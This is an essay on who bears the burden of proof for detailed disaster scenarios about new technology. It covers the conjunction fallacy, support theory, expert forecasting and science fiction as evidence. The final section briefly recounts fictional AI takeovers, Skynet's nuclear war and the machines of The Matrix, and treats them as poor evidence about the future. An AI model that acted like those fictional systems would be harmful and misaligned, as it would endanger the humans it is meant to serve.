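# The burden of proof for detailed scenarios of technological danger

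## What a burden of proof is and what a scenario claims

A burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim. If the person who has the duty gives none, the claim fails without anyone having to refute it. This matters for new technologies because warnings about them often take the form of a scenario, a step-by-step description of one course of future events that ends in serious harm. People have described such scenarios for particle colliders, human enhancement and artificial intelligence. Nobody can observe the future, so neither the person who warns nor the person who doubts can settle the matter by pointing to the facts, and they easily end up arguing about who has to prove what.

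Suppose a company has bred a bacterium that digests plastic waste and wants to use it in landfills. Anna opposes the plan and describes in ten steps how it ends in disaster. The bacterium leaks into the groundwater, a mutation lets it live in the cold, it reaches the plastic pipes that carry a city's drinking water, and so on until several countries have no safe water. Ben, who works for the company, says "Prove it," Anna says "Prove it won't happen," and neither has anything to add.

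### Who has to speak, and how well

The party with the burden of proof loses if the arguments run out without settling the issue. The legal theorists Prakken and Sartor explain in *A logical analysis of burdens of proof* that, in law, the burden of persuasion determines which party loses an issue if the evidence is balanced. Courts also recognise a smaller duty, the burden of production, which requires a party to bring some evidence on an issue. A party who brings none can lose before the jury considers the issue. Walton and Macagno (2010) note in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* that the burden of production can pass back and forth during a trial, while the burden of persuasion stays with one party throughout.

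Anna's ten steps do not yet meet even the burden of production, since a list of events is not evidence for any of them. If she adds a laboratory report in which the bacterium ate pipe material, she has produced some evidence, though she may still be far from persuading anyone. No rule then obliges Ben to answer, but he runs a risk if he stays silent. Prakken and Sartor call this pressure a tactical burden.

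The standard of proof is how strong Anna's reasons must be before she has met her burden. Walton and Macagno list the legal standards from weakest to strongest: a scintilla of evidence, a preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Criminal courts use the last because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than letting a guilty one go. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, includes the standard in the burden, which he defines as the strength of argument that one side needs to persuade the other. Keeping the two terms separate is more useful here, because Anna and Ben could agree that she must argue for her story and still disagree widely about how strong the argument has to be.

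Anna might answer that she doesn't have to prove anything, because the presumption is on her side. A presumption is whatever people treat as settled until someone argues successfully against it. Richard Whately, an English clergyman and logician, gave the classic account in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836), where he warned against confusing a presumption with a judgement about what is probable. When courts presume a prisoner innocent, they mean that the accuser has to prove the charge. They do not mean that most prisoners are innocent, and if they took innocence for granted they would have to release the prisoner at once.

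Whately held that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution. He argued that change is not a good in itself, so anyone who demands a change should show both that the present arrangement is inconvenient and that something better is possible. He also held that every restriction is in itself an evil, so there is a presumption against restrictions, and that one presumption can rebut another and shift the burden of proof to the other side.

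It is hard to say whom these rules favour when the technology is new. Ben can say that the existing arrangement is the law, which leaves the company free to use its bacterium, and that a ban would be both a change and a restriction. Anna can say that the existing arrangement is the landfills and water pipes as they now stand, which the company proposes to alter. Whately's rules give no way to choose between these descriptions, but the choice matters a great deal. Whately compared the holder of a presumption to troops in a fortress, who can hold out against an attack but may lose if they leave to fight in the open. If the presumption is Ben's and he still tries to prove that the bacterium can never escape, he will probably fail, and listeners may count his failure as a point for Anna.

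Her demand that he prove the disaster won't happen has a bad reputation in philosophy, largely because of an example in Russell (1952), *Is There a God?*. Russell imagined someone who claims that a china teapot is orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, and adds that it is too small for any telescope to find. Nobody could disprove this, but if the speaker then said that doubting the teapot was therefore presumptuous, people would rightly call it nonsense.

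The example shows that the lack of a disproof is not a reason to believe a claim. It does not show that a claim with no other support is false. In the essay, Russell declines to assert dogmatically that the universe has no purpose and says only that there is no evidence of one. The example also depends on background knowledge. Everyone knows how teapots get to where they are, and in 1952 nobody could put one into orbit. Anna's story is like the teapot if she can point to nothing that supports it, but not if she can point to earlier leaks from landfills or to related bacteria that have adapted to the cold.

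A lack of proof can also be a good premise. Walton gives two examples. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a spy, the investigators may tentatively conclude that he is not one. If Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, he is wise to treat it as loaded. The investigators are deciding what to believe, and a careful search that finds nothing is itself evidence. Larry has not searched and has no evidence that the gun is loaded, but he does not need any because he is deciding how to handle the gun.

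### Believing and acting

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford emphasized this difference in 2007. According to Walton and Macagno, they argued that the burden of proof belongs to law and that scholars of argument had been too hasty in applying it to ordinary discussion. Their own account of argument is Bayesian. A person starts with a prior probability, the degree of confidence held before seeing the evidence, and raises or lowers it as evidence comes in. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false.

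Suppose Ben starts out 1 percent confident that the bacterium will attack water pipes, which is odds of 1 to 99. He then reads about a test result that is ten times as likely if the bacterium will attack pipes as if it won't. His odds become 10 to 99, and his confidence rises to about 9 percent. This calculation has no default winner and no threshold his confidence must reach before it counts. A court does need a threshold, because it must convict or acquit, and this means someone can fail to reach it.

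Walton and Macagno reply that everyday argument has the same underlying structure as a trial. They use an example from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which an owner wants an investor to put money into a property and a rival opposes it. The investor will pay only if convinced that the property is profitable, so if the investor stays in doubt, the rival wins even without making an argument. Wigmore added that staying silent is still a risk for the rival, since a very weak argument from the owner might be enough. This is a good example of a burden outside the courtroom, but the investor is deciding whether to spend money, so it fits Hahn and Oaksford's view at least as well as their critics'.

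A more convincing answer separates having evidence from supplying it. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) argues that when people want only to know the truth, neither side needs better evidence than the other, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. When it comes to supplying evidence, a discussion goes faster if some people have to speak first. Someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct should say why, and the others need not prove the extinction again each time. So Ben may fairly ask Anna to begin, but this is a rule for orderly conversation and doesn't affect how probable her story is.

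People need more evidence for one conclusion than for its opposite when they must act on the answer and the possible mistakes are not equally bad. Aijaz and colleagues describe a man who has come to clean the gutters and finds that only his brother's ladder is long enough. He should not climb it without good evidence that it is safe, but he can stay on the ground without any evidence that it is unsafe. Let p be the probability that the ladder is safe, g the value of clean gutters, and l the loss from a fall. Climbing is worthwhile when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l, or when p is greater than l / (g + l). If a fall is 99 times as bad as clean gutters are good, he needs to be more than 99 percent sure, so he can sensibly refuse to climb a ladder that he believes is safe. By contrast, a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road should take the likelier road, because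 a wrong turn to the left is as bad as a wrong turn to the right.

The dispute over the bacterium therefore involves two burdens. The burden on belief is what someone must show before a claim deserves a given degree of confidence, and the burden on action is what they must show before the claim justifies a precaution, a restriction or a ban. Ben can be right that Anna's story is improbable while Anna is right that the company should put a second liner under the landfill. Because a liner costs far less than a worldwide ban, the story might justify the liner without coming close to justifying the ban. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a danger, concerns the burden on action and gives no reason to think the danger more probable.

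### What the ten steps are for

Ben has asked Anna to prove "it", but neither of them has said what "it" is. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) finds broad agreement in the scenario-planning literature that a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future, and that it belongs to a set of stories that planners prepare as alternatives to one another, whereas Anna has only one. An event is possible if nothing rules it out, plausible if there is some reason to take it seriously, and probable if it is more likely than not, or likely to some stated degree. People disagree about how plausible a story must be before anyone should discuss it. A teaching page from Aalto University sorts scenarios by whether they address what will happen, what can happen or how to reach a target.

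Anna may only be trying to prove that a disaster could happen. If the company has said that its bacterium cannot harm a water supply under any circumstances, she can refute that claim by describing one coherent path from the landfill to the tap. Each step has to be possible given the steps before it, but it doesn't have to be likely. Detail helps because an impossible step is easier to spot in a precise story than in a vague one. Proving that a disaster is possible achieves little, however, because many things are possible and few of them are worth spending money to prevent.

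She may instead be illustrating a general argument, for instance that nobody can recall a living thing once it is loose in the environment. In that case the argument has to support her conclusion. Whately observed that a supposed case asserts no fact, so it is unfair to object that the fact is false. Cicero had earlier criticized philosophers for objecting to Plato's tale of the ring of Gyges, which made its wearer invisible, because no such ring ever existed. If Ben shows that step six gets the chemistry of the pipes wrong, he has discredited an illustration, but the argument may still be sound.

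Anna cannot count an illustration as extra evidence. Whately held that an invented case used as an argument has weight only if its outcome would be likely in the supposed circumstances. Socrates' example of sailors who choose their steersman by lot passes this test, because anyone can see that the lot might fall on a man who cannot steer. The fable of the countryman who obtains control of the weather from Jupiter and then loses his crops fails it, because only the storyteller's word connects the control to the loss. Adding more such fables would not strengthen the argument.

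A scenario can also test a plan. Perhaps the company has an emergency procedure for leaks, and Anna wants to know what the staff would do if a leak went unnoticed for a month. She has to show that this situation is plausible enough to deserve an afternoon of the company's time, and that the procedure would fail in it. She doesn't have to predict that it will happen, just as people who run fire drills don't have to predict a fire. A set of scenarios is useful here because a procedure that works in one may fail in another.

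The story's probability becomes the whole question only when she offers it as a forecast. A forecaster has to say how likely the complete chain of events is, and two rules of probability apply. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two things both happen is never higher than the probability of either one. Every case in which the bacterium leaks and reaches the pipes is also a case in which it leaks, but it may also leak without reaching the pipes. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this rule perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability.

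The chain rule gives the exact figure for a sequence of events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The conditional probability "P(B given A)" is the probability of B assuming A is true. Let A be a leak, B the arrival of the bacterium in the water pipes, and C the failure of the pipes. If P(A) is 0.5, P(B given A) is 0.4, and P(C given A and B) is 0.3, then the three-step story has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 percent.

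The suppositions are easy to drop by mistake. If the bacterium can reach the pipes only by leaking, the overall probability that it reaches them is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Multiplying this 0.2 by the 0.5 for the leak would give 0.1 for the first two steps together, which is half the correct figure because it counts the leak twice.

Anna's full story has ten steps. Even if each step had a 90 percent chance given everything before it, the whole story would have only about a 35 percent chance. But this is the probability of the disaster happening by exactly the route she described. The bacterium might ruin a water supply in some other way, so the disaster is at least as probable as her story and may be much more probable.

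## Why detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

Ben knows that a chain of ten events is less probable than the last event alone, but he may still find Anna's full story easier to believe than a bare claim that the bacterium could ruin a water supply. Psychologists have studied this reaction since the 1970s and have found it in students, doctors and professional forecasters.

### The bank teller and the invasion of Poland

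Tversky and Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the undergraduates whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller. That option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

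Training in statistics only partly protected people from this mistake. In one version, participants ranked eight statements, including the two in question, by probability. Among doctoral students in decision science at Stanford, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, 85 percent ranked the more detailed statement as more probable than the simpler one. They may not have compared the two directly. When other graduate students with statistical training rated only those two statements on a nine-point scale, 36 percent made the same mistake, compared with 82 percent of undergraduates.

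Knowledge of the subject did not help either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians about cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. On average, 91 percent of the physicians ranked a combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers showed the mistake to another group of doctors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

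The experiment most relevant to disaster scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for both events. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they distort an ordinary average.) The estimate for both events was more than three times as high, even though both together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

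University students showed the same pattern with natural disasters. One group put the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2 percent. Another group, asked about a California earthquake causing such a flood, put the chance at 3.1 percent.

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so the contradiction is between the groups' answers, not within any one person's. This makes the experiment a better model of public debate than the Linda problem, because people who hear a detailed scenario seldom hear the short version too. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages do not measure how often people make the mistake in ordinary life.

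### Why a good detail seems to make up for a weak one

Tversky and Kahneman argue that when people are asked how probable something is, they answer an easier question, which is how well the description fits the picture in their minds. This fit is called representativeness. In one test, 88 students ranked the statements about Linda by how closely she resembled the typical member of each group. Their average ranking matched other students' ranking by probability almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers left out Linda's personality and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone gave the right answer.

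People can distinguish how well something fits a stereotype from how common it is if the question directs them to one or the other. In one group, 65 percent said that divorcing more than four times is more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another, 83 percent said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than divorce more than four times. Repeated divorce is part of the stereotype because people think it is more common among actresses than among other women, but they know that it is still rare.

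A plausible cause can make a story about events more convincing, just as a good fit can. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a meek, secretive trader who had been convicted of smuggling and was under police investigation, and asked them to rank what the police might find. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50 percent did. The added motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only make the finding less probable, but it also explains why such a man would kill anyone.

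Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the cause and effect are together, and that the higher first probability then raises their estimate of the second. If Ben thinks the pipes would almost certainly fail once the bacterium reached them, he may overestimate the probability of the whole story, including the doubtful steps that bring the bacterium there.

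In *Burdensome Details* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, explains how a plausible claim can make an implausible one easier to believe. He cites a 1981 experiment in which 68 percent of participants thought it more likely that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. Cutting support to local governments sounded like something Reagan would do, but supporting unwed mothers did not, and Yudkowsky says the two impressions "average out."

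Suppose the cut has a probability of 1/2, the support has a probability of 1/16, and the two are independent. The probability of both is 1/2 × 1/16, or about 3 percent. Their average is about 28 percent, far above the 6 percent for the support alone. Anyone who averages the probabilities will therefore think that adding the cut makes the scenario more probable.

Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people also make the opposite mistake, often judging "A or B" less likely than one of the two events, although an extra alternative can never make a statement less probable. Averaging the probabilities of the two events would produce this error too.

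But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because an average always lies between the figures being averaged. Tversky and Kahneman told 96 Stanford students about Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. Nearly half of them thought he was more likely to both run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one.

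*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of the research, instead favours the explanation that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports an added detail. It draws on experiments that Tentori and colleagues published in 2013. Participants learned that a person had a degree in violin performance, then chose the most probable of three descriptions: an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, and an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Most people considered owning an umbrella more probable than giving music lessons, but the degree is evidence only for the lessons. Among the participants who committed the fallacy, 83 percent chose the mountaineer who gives lessons. If they had been averaging probabilities, more of them should have chosen the umbrella.

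This suggests that a detail persuades when something else in the story gives a reason to expect it. According to the review, people are also more accurate, and more consistent over time, when they judge how strongly evidence supports a claim than when they judge how probable the claim is. Ben may be right that a leak would make contamination more likely and that contamination would make damage to the pipes more likely. His mistake would be to conclude from this that the whole chain is likely.

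### A separate reason for each detail

Yudkowsky advises taking the details apart and asking how anybody knows each one. He describes someone who had fallen for a theory that universes replicate through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do so. The theory's supporters offered some evidence that universes replicate, but the claims about black holes and civilisations still need evidence of their own. He also objects to a story of nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by an international control agreement and an arms race follows, because the storyteller has given no reason why the country should be China.

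He suggests measuring the burden in bits. Each halving of a probability adds one bit, so a claim with a probability of 1/2 has a burden of one bit and a claim with a probability of 1/16 has a burden of four. Together, the two claims about Reagan have a burden of five bits, or 1 chance in 32. No claim can reduce the total, so someone who counts this way cannot mistake a further claim for one that makes the story more probable.

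Yudkowsky also says that the forecasters in Istanbul should have recoiled from the word "and" and cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. A fixed penalty is too crude for a general rule, because the right reduction depends on how probable the added detail is given the rest of the story. If 99 percent of cities in the region have plastic pipes, saying that the pipes are plastic lowers the probability of Anna's story by only 1 percent. Naming one city out of a hundred equally likely ones lowers it by 99 percent. Someone who cuts an estimate sharply for every "and", whatever follows it, will commit the multiple stage fallacy and reach a figure that is far too low.

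Anna can deal with an unsupported detail by finding evidence for it or by withdrawing it. Her warning does not depend on which city loses its water, so she can replace the city's name with "some city" and recover the probability she lost by naming it. She cannot withdraw the claim that the bacterium survives in cold groundwater, because it must survive there to reach the pipes. Yudkowsky's question is most useful for separating the details the argument needs from those that only make it vivid.

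Ben has to answer the same question about his own story. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If the company's safety plan has ten steps that must all work, and each has a 95 percent chance of working given that the earlier ones did, the plan has only about a 60 percent chance of succeeding as described. A smooth account of how the staff will keep the bacterium in the landfill can therefore mislead people just as Anna's account of its escape can.

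### Whether people have misunderstood the question

Many critics have argued that the participants answered a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask. In everyday English "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and Linda the feminist bank teller is arguably more believable than Linda the bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking 60 students which statement they would bet on if they could win $10. The share who chose the feminist bank teller fell from 85 to 56 percent. Other researchers later used real money, and according to the review most participants still chose the combination.

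People may also take "Linda is a bank teller," when they see it next to the longer statement, to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman changed it to say that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, and 57 percent still rated the combination higher. Later experimenters offered "a bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate choice, so that nobody had reason to read the short statement that way. The error became less common but did not disappear. The forecasters in Istanbul could not have misread their question this way because, as Yudkowsky notes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one of the statements, so nothing suggested that a suspension of relations meant one without an invasion.

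The word "and" is ambiguous too. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is also inviting colleagues who are not friends. Some experimenters therefore reminded participants that both events had to happen for a bet to pay, and others checked afterwards how participants had understood the sentence. According to the review, misreadings of all these kinds inflated the early figures, but a suitable scenario can still produce the fallacy in more than half of people's judgements.

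Whether a question asks for percentages or counts makes a bigger difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first. The error rate dropped to 25 percent when the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group. It dropped to 11 percent among students who also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55 before estimating how many met both conditions.

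Critics can fairly say that such a large drop is evidence against the fallacy being a fixed defect in human reasoning. It also suggests a practical remedy for Ben. He can imagine 100 companies that release a similar bacterium, estimate how many have a leak, then how many of those leaks reach the water pipes, and so on. He has no real record of 100 such companies, so his numbers may be badly wrong. But none will be larger than the one before it, because he is counting each group within the previous one.

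Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) go further in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, arguing that the participants usually made no mistake. They contrast games of chance with ordinary life. Everyone knows the same things about a fair die, and rolling it teaches nobody anything new about it. In ordinary life, people expect to learn from what happens and suspect that others know more than they do. Under these conditions, they say, people call an outcome likely if it would not surprise them much.

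It would be surprising to learn that Linda is a bank teller, because that suggests she has grown more conservative since her student days. Learning that she is also a feminist makes her seem more like her earlier self, so the longer statement requires a smaller change of mind. Maguire and colleagues prove mathematically that this can happen, using a measure of surprise based on the length of the shortest computer program that could describe an outcome. For example, four heads in a row make a coin look biased. Adding two tails makes the sequence look more ordinary, although a fair coin produces the longer sequence less often.

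They also ran two experiments with computer science students. In the first, 64 percent of the students who read a short description of Linda chose the feminist bank teller. Other students read that programmers had searched a social media database for a record with Linda's name, age and other characteristics, and that the search happened to return one record. Only 39 percent of them thought the record was more likely to belong to a feminist bank teller than to a bank teller.

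The second experiment used a simulated die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could bet that the second of two rolls would be red, which has a probability of 1/3, or that the first would be green and the second red, which has a probability of 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9. The share who chose the worse bet fell from 61 percent at the start to 29 percent after 30 rounds.

These results fit the theory, but they also fit simpler explanations. Students who play 30 rounds may just learn which bet wins more often. Maguire and colleagues admit that their experiments are "mere sketches" and that other theories could account for them. But they place the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the effect needs a psychological explanation, because their theory makes fewer assumptions. Simplicity may be a good reason to test a theory first, but it cannot show that the people who chose the worse bet made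 a good choice.

The Maynooth group is less convincing when it says that the conjunction rule fails wherever people can learn from events. The rule depends only on the fact that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, it holds whether or not the two events are independent, and it still applies to a person who expects to learn a great deal from Linda's job. Maguire and colleagues replace probability with a measure of surprise, and that measure is what violates the rule. They accept that a bet on the combination can never pay out as often as a bet on one part of it.

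Which of these measures people need for a disaster scenario depends on what they want to know. If Ben only wants to know which story would disturb his view of the world least, he may prefer the longer one. But the company deciding whether to pay for a second liner needs to know how often the money would be well spent, and it can't judge that from how unsurprising a story is.

### Imagining a disaster

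Stories can make a claim more believable even without adding detail to it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), the psychologist John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had received new information about the campaign.

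Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found similar effects for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested, in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*. They also visited homeowners who could soon subscribe to cable television. They told some about its advantages and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying them. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47 percent of the second.

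Derek Koehler reviewed this kind of research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that any task that makes people temporarily treat a claim as true is enough to raise their confidence in it. People who explain why an event happened start from the event when they look at the evidence, so they find facts that lead up to it and neglect facts that lead to other outcomes. Thinking through a different outcome can reduce the effect. A reader who follows Anna's ten steps to the end has temporarily treated them as true, and so did Anna when she thought of them.

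Ben need not ignore how the story changed his mind. He may have become more worried because he spent ten minutes picturing a city without water, or because the story made him think about the pipes for the first time.

### What a short description leaves out

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler took up this second possibility in *Support Theory* (1994). According to their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the basic formula. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

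P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging. According to the theory, support usually grows when someone "unpacks" a general description by replacing it with a list of the specific ways the event could happen. For example, "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" gets at least as much support as "homicide", although every homicide is one or the other.

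Suppose that for Ben the claim "the bacterium ruins a water supply" has a support of 2 and the claim "it does not" has a support of 8. He will judge the probability of disaster to be 2/10, or 20 percent. Anna now tells him that the bacterium could attack the pipes, clog the filters at the treatment plant or do damage in some other way, and the support for disaster rises to 4. His judgement becomes 4/12, or 33 percent, although the bacterium has not changed. If the company had instead listed all the things that could stop the same bacterium, doubling the support for safety to 16, he would have said 2/18, or 11 percent.

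Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a young woman with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above." The other half also gave probabilities for appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that she had only one condition and that their figures should add up to 100 percent.

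The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. Those with the longer list gave the three additional diseases and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, although these cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31 to 16 percent. Appendicitis is a well-known illness, but either the doctors who did not see it listed gave too little weight to the group of conditions that included it, or the doctors who did see it gave that group too much.

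In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. They asked each of 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14 percent for dying in hospital, 26 percent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living more than ten years. Since exactly one of these must happen, the figures should add up to 100 percent, but they came to 164. The physicians gave extra weight to the outcome they were asked about.

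People exaggerate the probability of a specific outcome when the alternative is a mixture of outcomes that nobody has named. They do not generally exaggerate the probability of whatever a question asks about. When 149 medical students judged the same patient's chances, one half gave him a 78 percent chance of surviving his hospital stay and the other half gave him a 21 percent chance of dying during it, for a total of 99 percent.

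Koehler and colleagues found that evidence fitting every possibility can make this worse, because each possibility looks stronger when people consider it on its own. They asked 115 people at Stanford to guess a social science student's main subject from one course the student had taken. The subject had to be economics, political science, psychology or sociology, but only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that totaled 100 percent or less. Evidence that fits all four subjects should leave the total unchanged, but the totals were higher for a statistics course, which suits all four, than for a course in French literature, which suits none of them well.

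The same could happen with a new technology. Evidence that the bacterium grows fast supports Anna's story about pipes, but it also supports a second story about filters and a third about boats. A listener who hears the stories on different days may raise the probability of each one without accounting for the others.

Unpacking can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a woman with fever and a headache who had long been taking steroids for lupus, an immune disease. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20 percent of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also named several more serious conditions, 32 percent did. A list of specific dangers can thus make people more willing to take a precaution without giving them any new evidence of those dangers.

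Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, as they nearly did for the medical students. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the totals were above and below 100 percent, and they propose a modified theory. The formula is therefore an approximation, too imprecise for calculating how much a particular story has inflated a particular estimate.

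### When every story seems likely

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same problem in the forecasts of political specialists, which he studied for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and are readier to doubt themselves. Foxes made better forecasts and were better at changing their minds. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved their probabilities about 59 percent as far as they should have after a surprising result, and hedgehogs only 19 percent.

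This openness became a weakness in scenario exercises. Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed possible futures, including several in which Canada broke up or held together, and to estimate how probable each was. As the experts considered more specific possibilities, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes began to add up to more than one. Foxes were especially prone to this because they could see something plausible in almost every story. CXO Advisory, an investment research service, calls this the danger of open-mindedness in its summary of the book.

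A total above 100 percent proves that at least one of the estimates is too high, but not which one. Suppose an expert gives 60 percent to a peaceful settlement, 50 percent to a long stalemate and 40 percent to a breakup, and no other outcome is possible. Dividing each figure by the total of 150 percent gives 40, 33 and 27 percent, which is consistent but may still be wrong. The expert might have overrated only the stalemate, in which case the 40 percent for a breakup was right and lowering it to 27 percent made it worse.

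The Istanbul experiment leaves the same doubt. One group of forecasters gave 0.14 percent to a suspension of relations, and a second gave 0.47 percent to an invasion of Poland followed by a suspension. These figures cannot both be right. Yudkowsky wants the second group to cut its estimate, and perhaps the vivid invasion did lead its members to estimate too high. But the first group may have failed to think of Poland, in which case it should have raised its estimate to at least the probability of the longer story. Yudkowsky himself says that the forecasters might have done better if they had thought about possible reasons for a break. Neither event happened in 1983, but that was likely whether the true chance was 0.14 percent or 0.47 percent.

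So neither the Linda problem nor the study of doctors who gave too little weight to appendicitis settles the disagreement between Anna and Ben. A record of similar cases would help them more. The physicians in Tel Aviv had clearly overrated the outcomes they were considering, because every group's average estimate was higher than the frequency in published studies of heart patients. Without such a record, Anna and Ben can at least describe both sides in equal detail, as Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to do, by listing the ways the bacterium could reach a water supply and the ways it could fail to, and checking that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. If Anna's route through the pipes is one of six that Ben had never considered, he should probably raise his estimate of the danger, even if he still thinks her ten steps will never happen in that order.

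## Science fiction as evidence about the future

Ben may have seen a film in which a microbe escapes from a laboratory and destroys a city. Remembering it could make Anna's ten steps seem more likely because they feel familiar, or too silly to discuss because they feel like entertainment. The film's writers knew nothing about her bacterium, so the film gives him no good reason for either reaction.

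### Why a film is not a forecast

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky argues against starting from science fiction when discussing advanced AI. He reports that when he brings up the subject, more than half the time the first reply mentions the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world. Nobody claims that these films are true, so Yudkowsky has to explain how a story can mislead people who don't believe it.

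Part of his explanation is that storytellers choose events for their drama. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out in 2002 that films rarely show humanity dying out suddenly with nothing to replace it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat robots, but it would be less fun to watch. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, called it "a science-fiction slasher film," according to Adom Online's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears*.

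Under Bayes' rule, a film about a robot revolt is evidence for a real one only if writers are more likely to make such a film if robots will revolt than if they won't. A revolt is a good plot either way, so the film barely changes the odds.

An author who knows the subject might still deserve some attention. Yudkowsky describes a discussion in which someone doubted that connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, and cited a character in a novel by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. The character had the most advanced technology in the book but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional character. Vinge's own opinion could count as evidence, but the novel is a poor guide to it, because he may have weakened the character to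 suit the plot.

A storyteller also cannot express uncertainty about details. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and then make hundreds of other choices without evidence. The title then stands for all of these choices, so people who ask whether "*The Matrix*" could happen easily forget how many details they are asking about.

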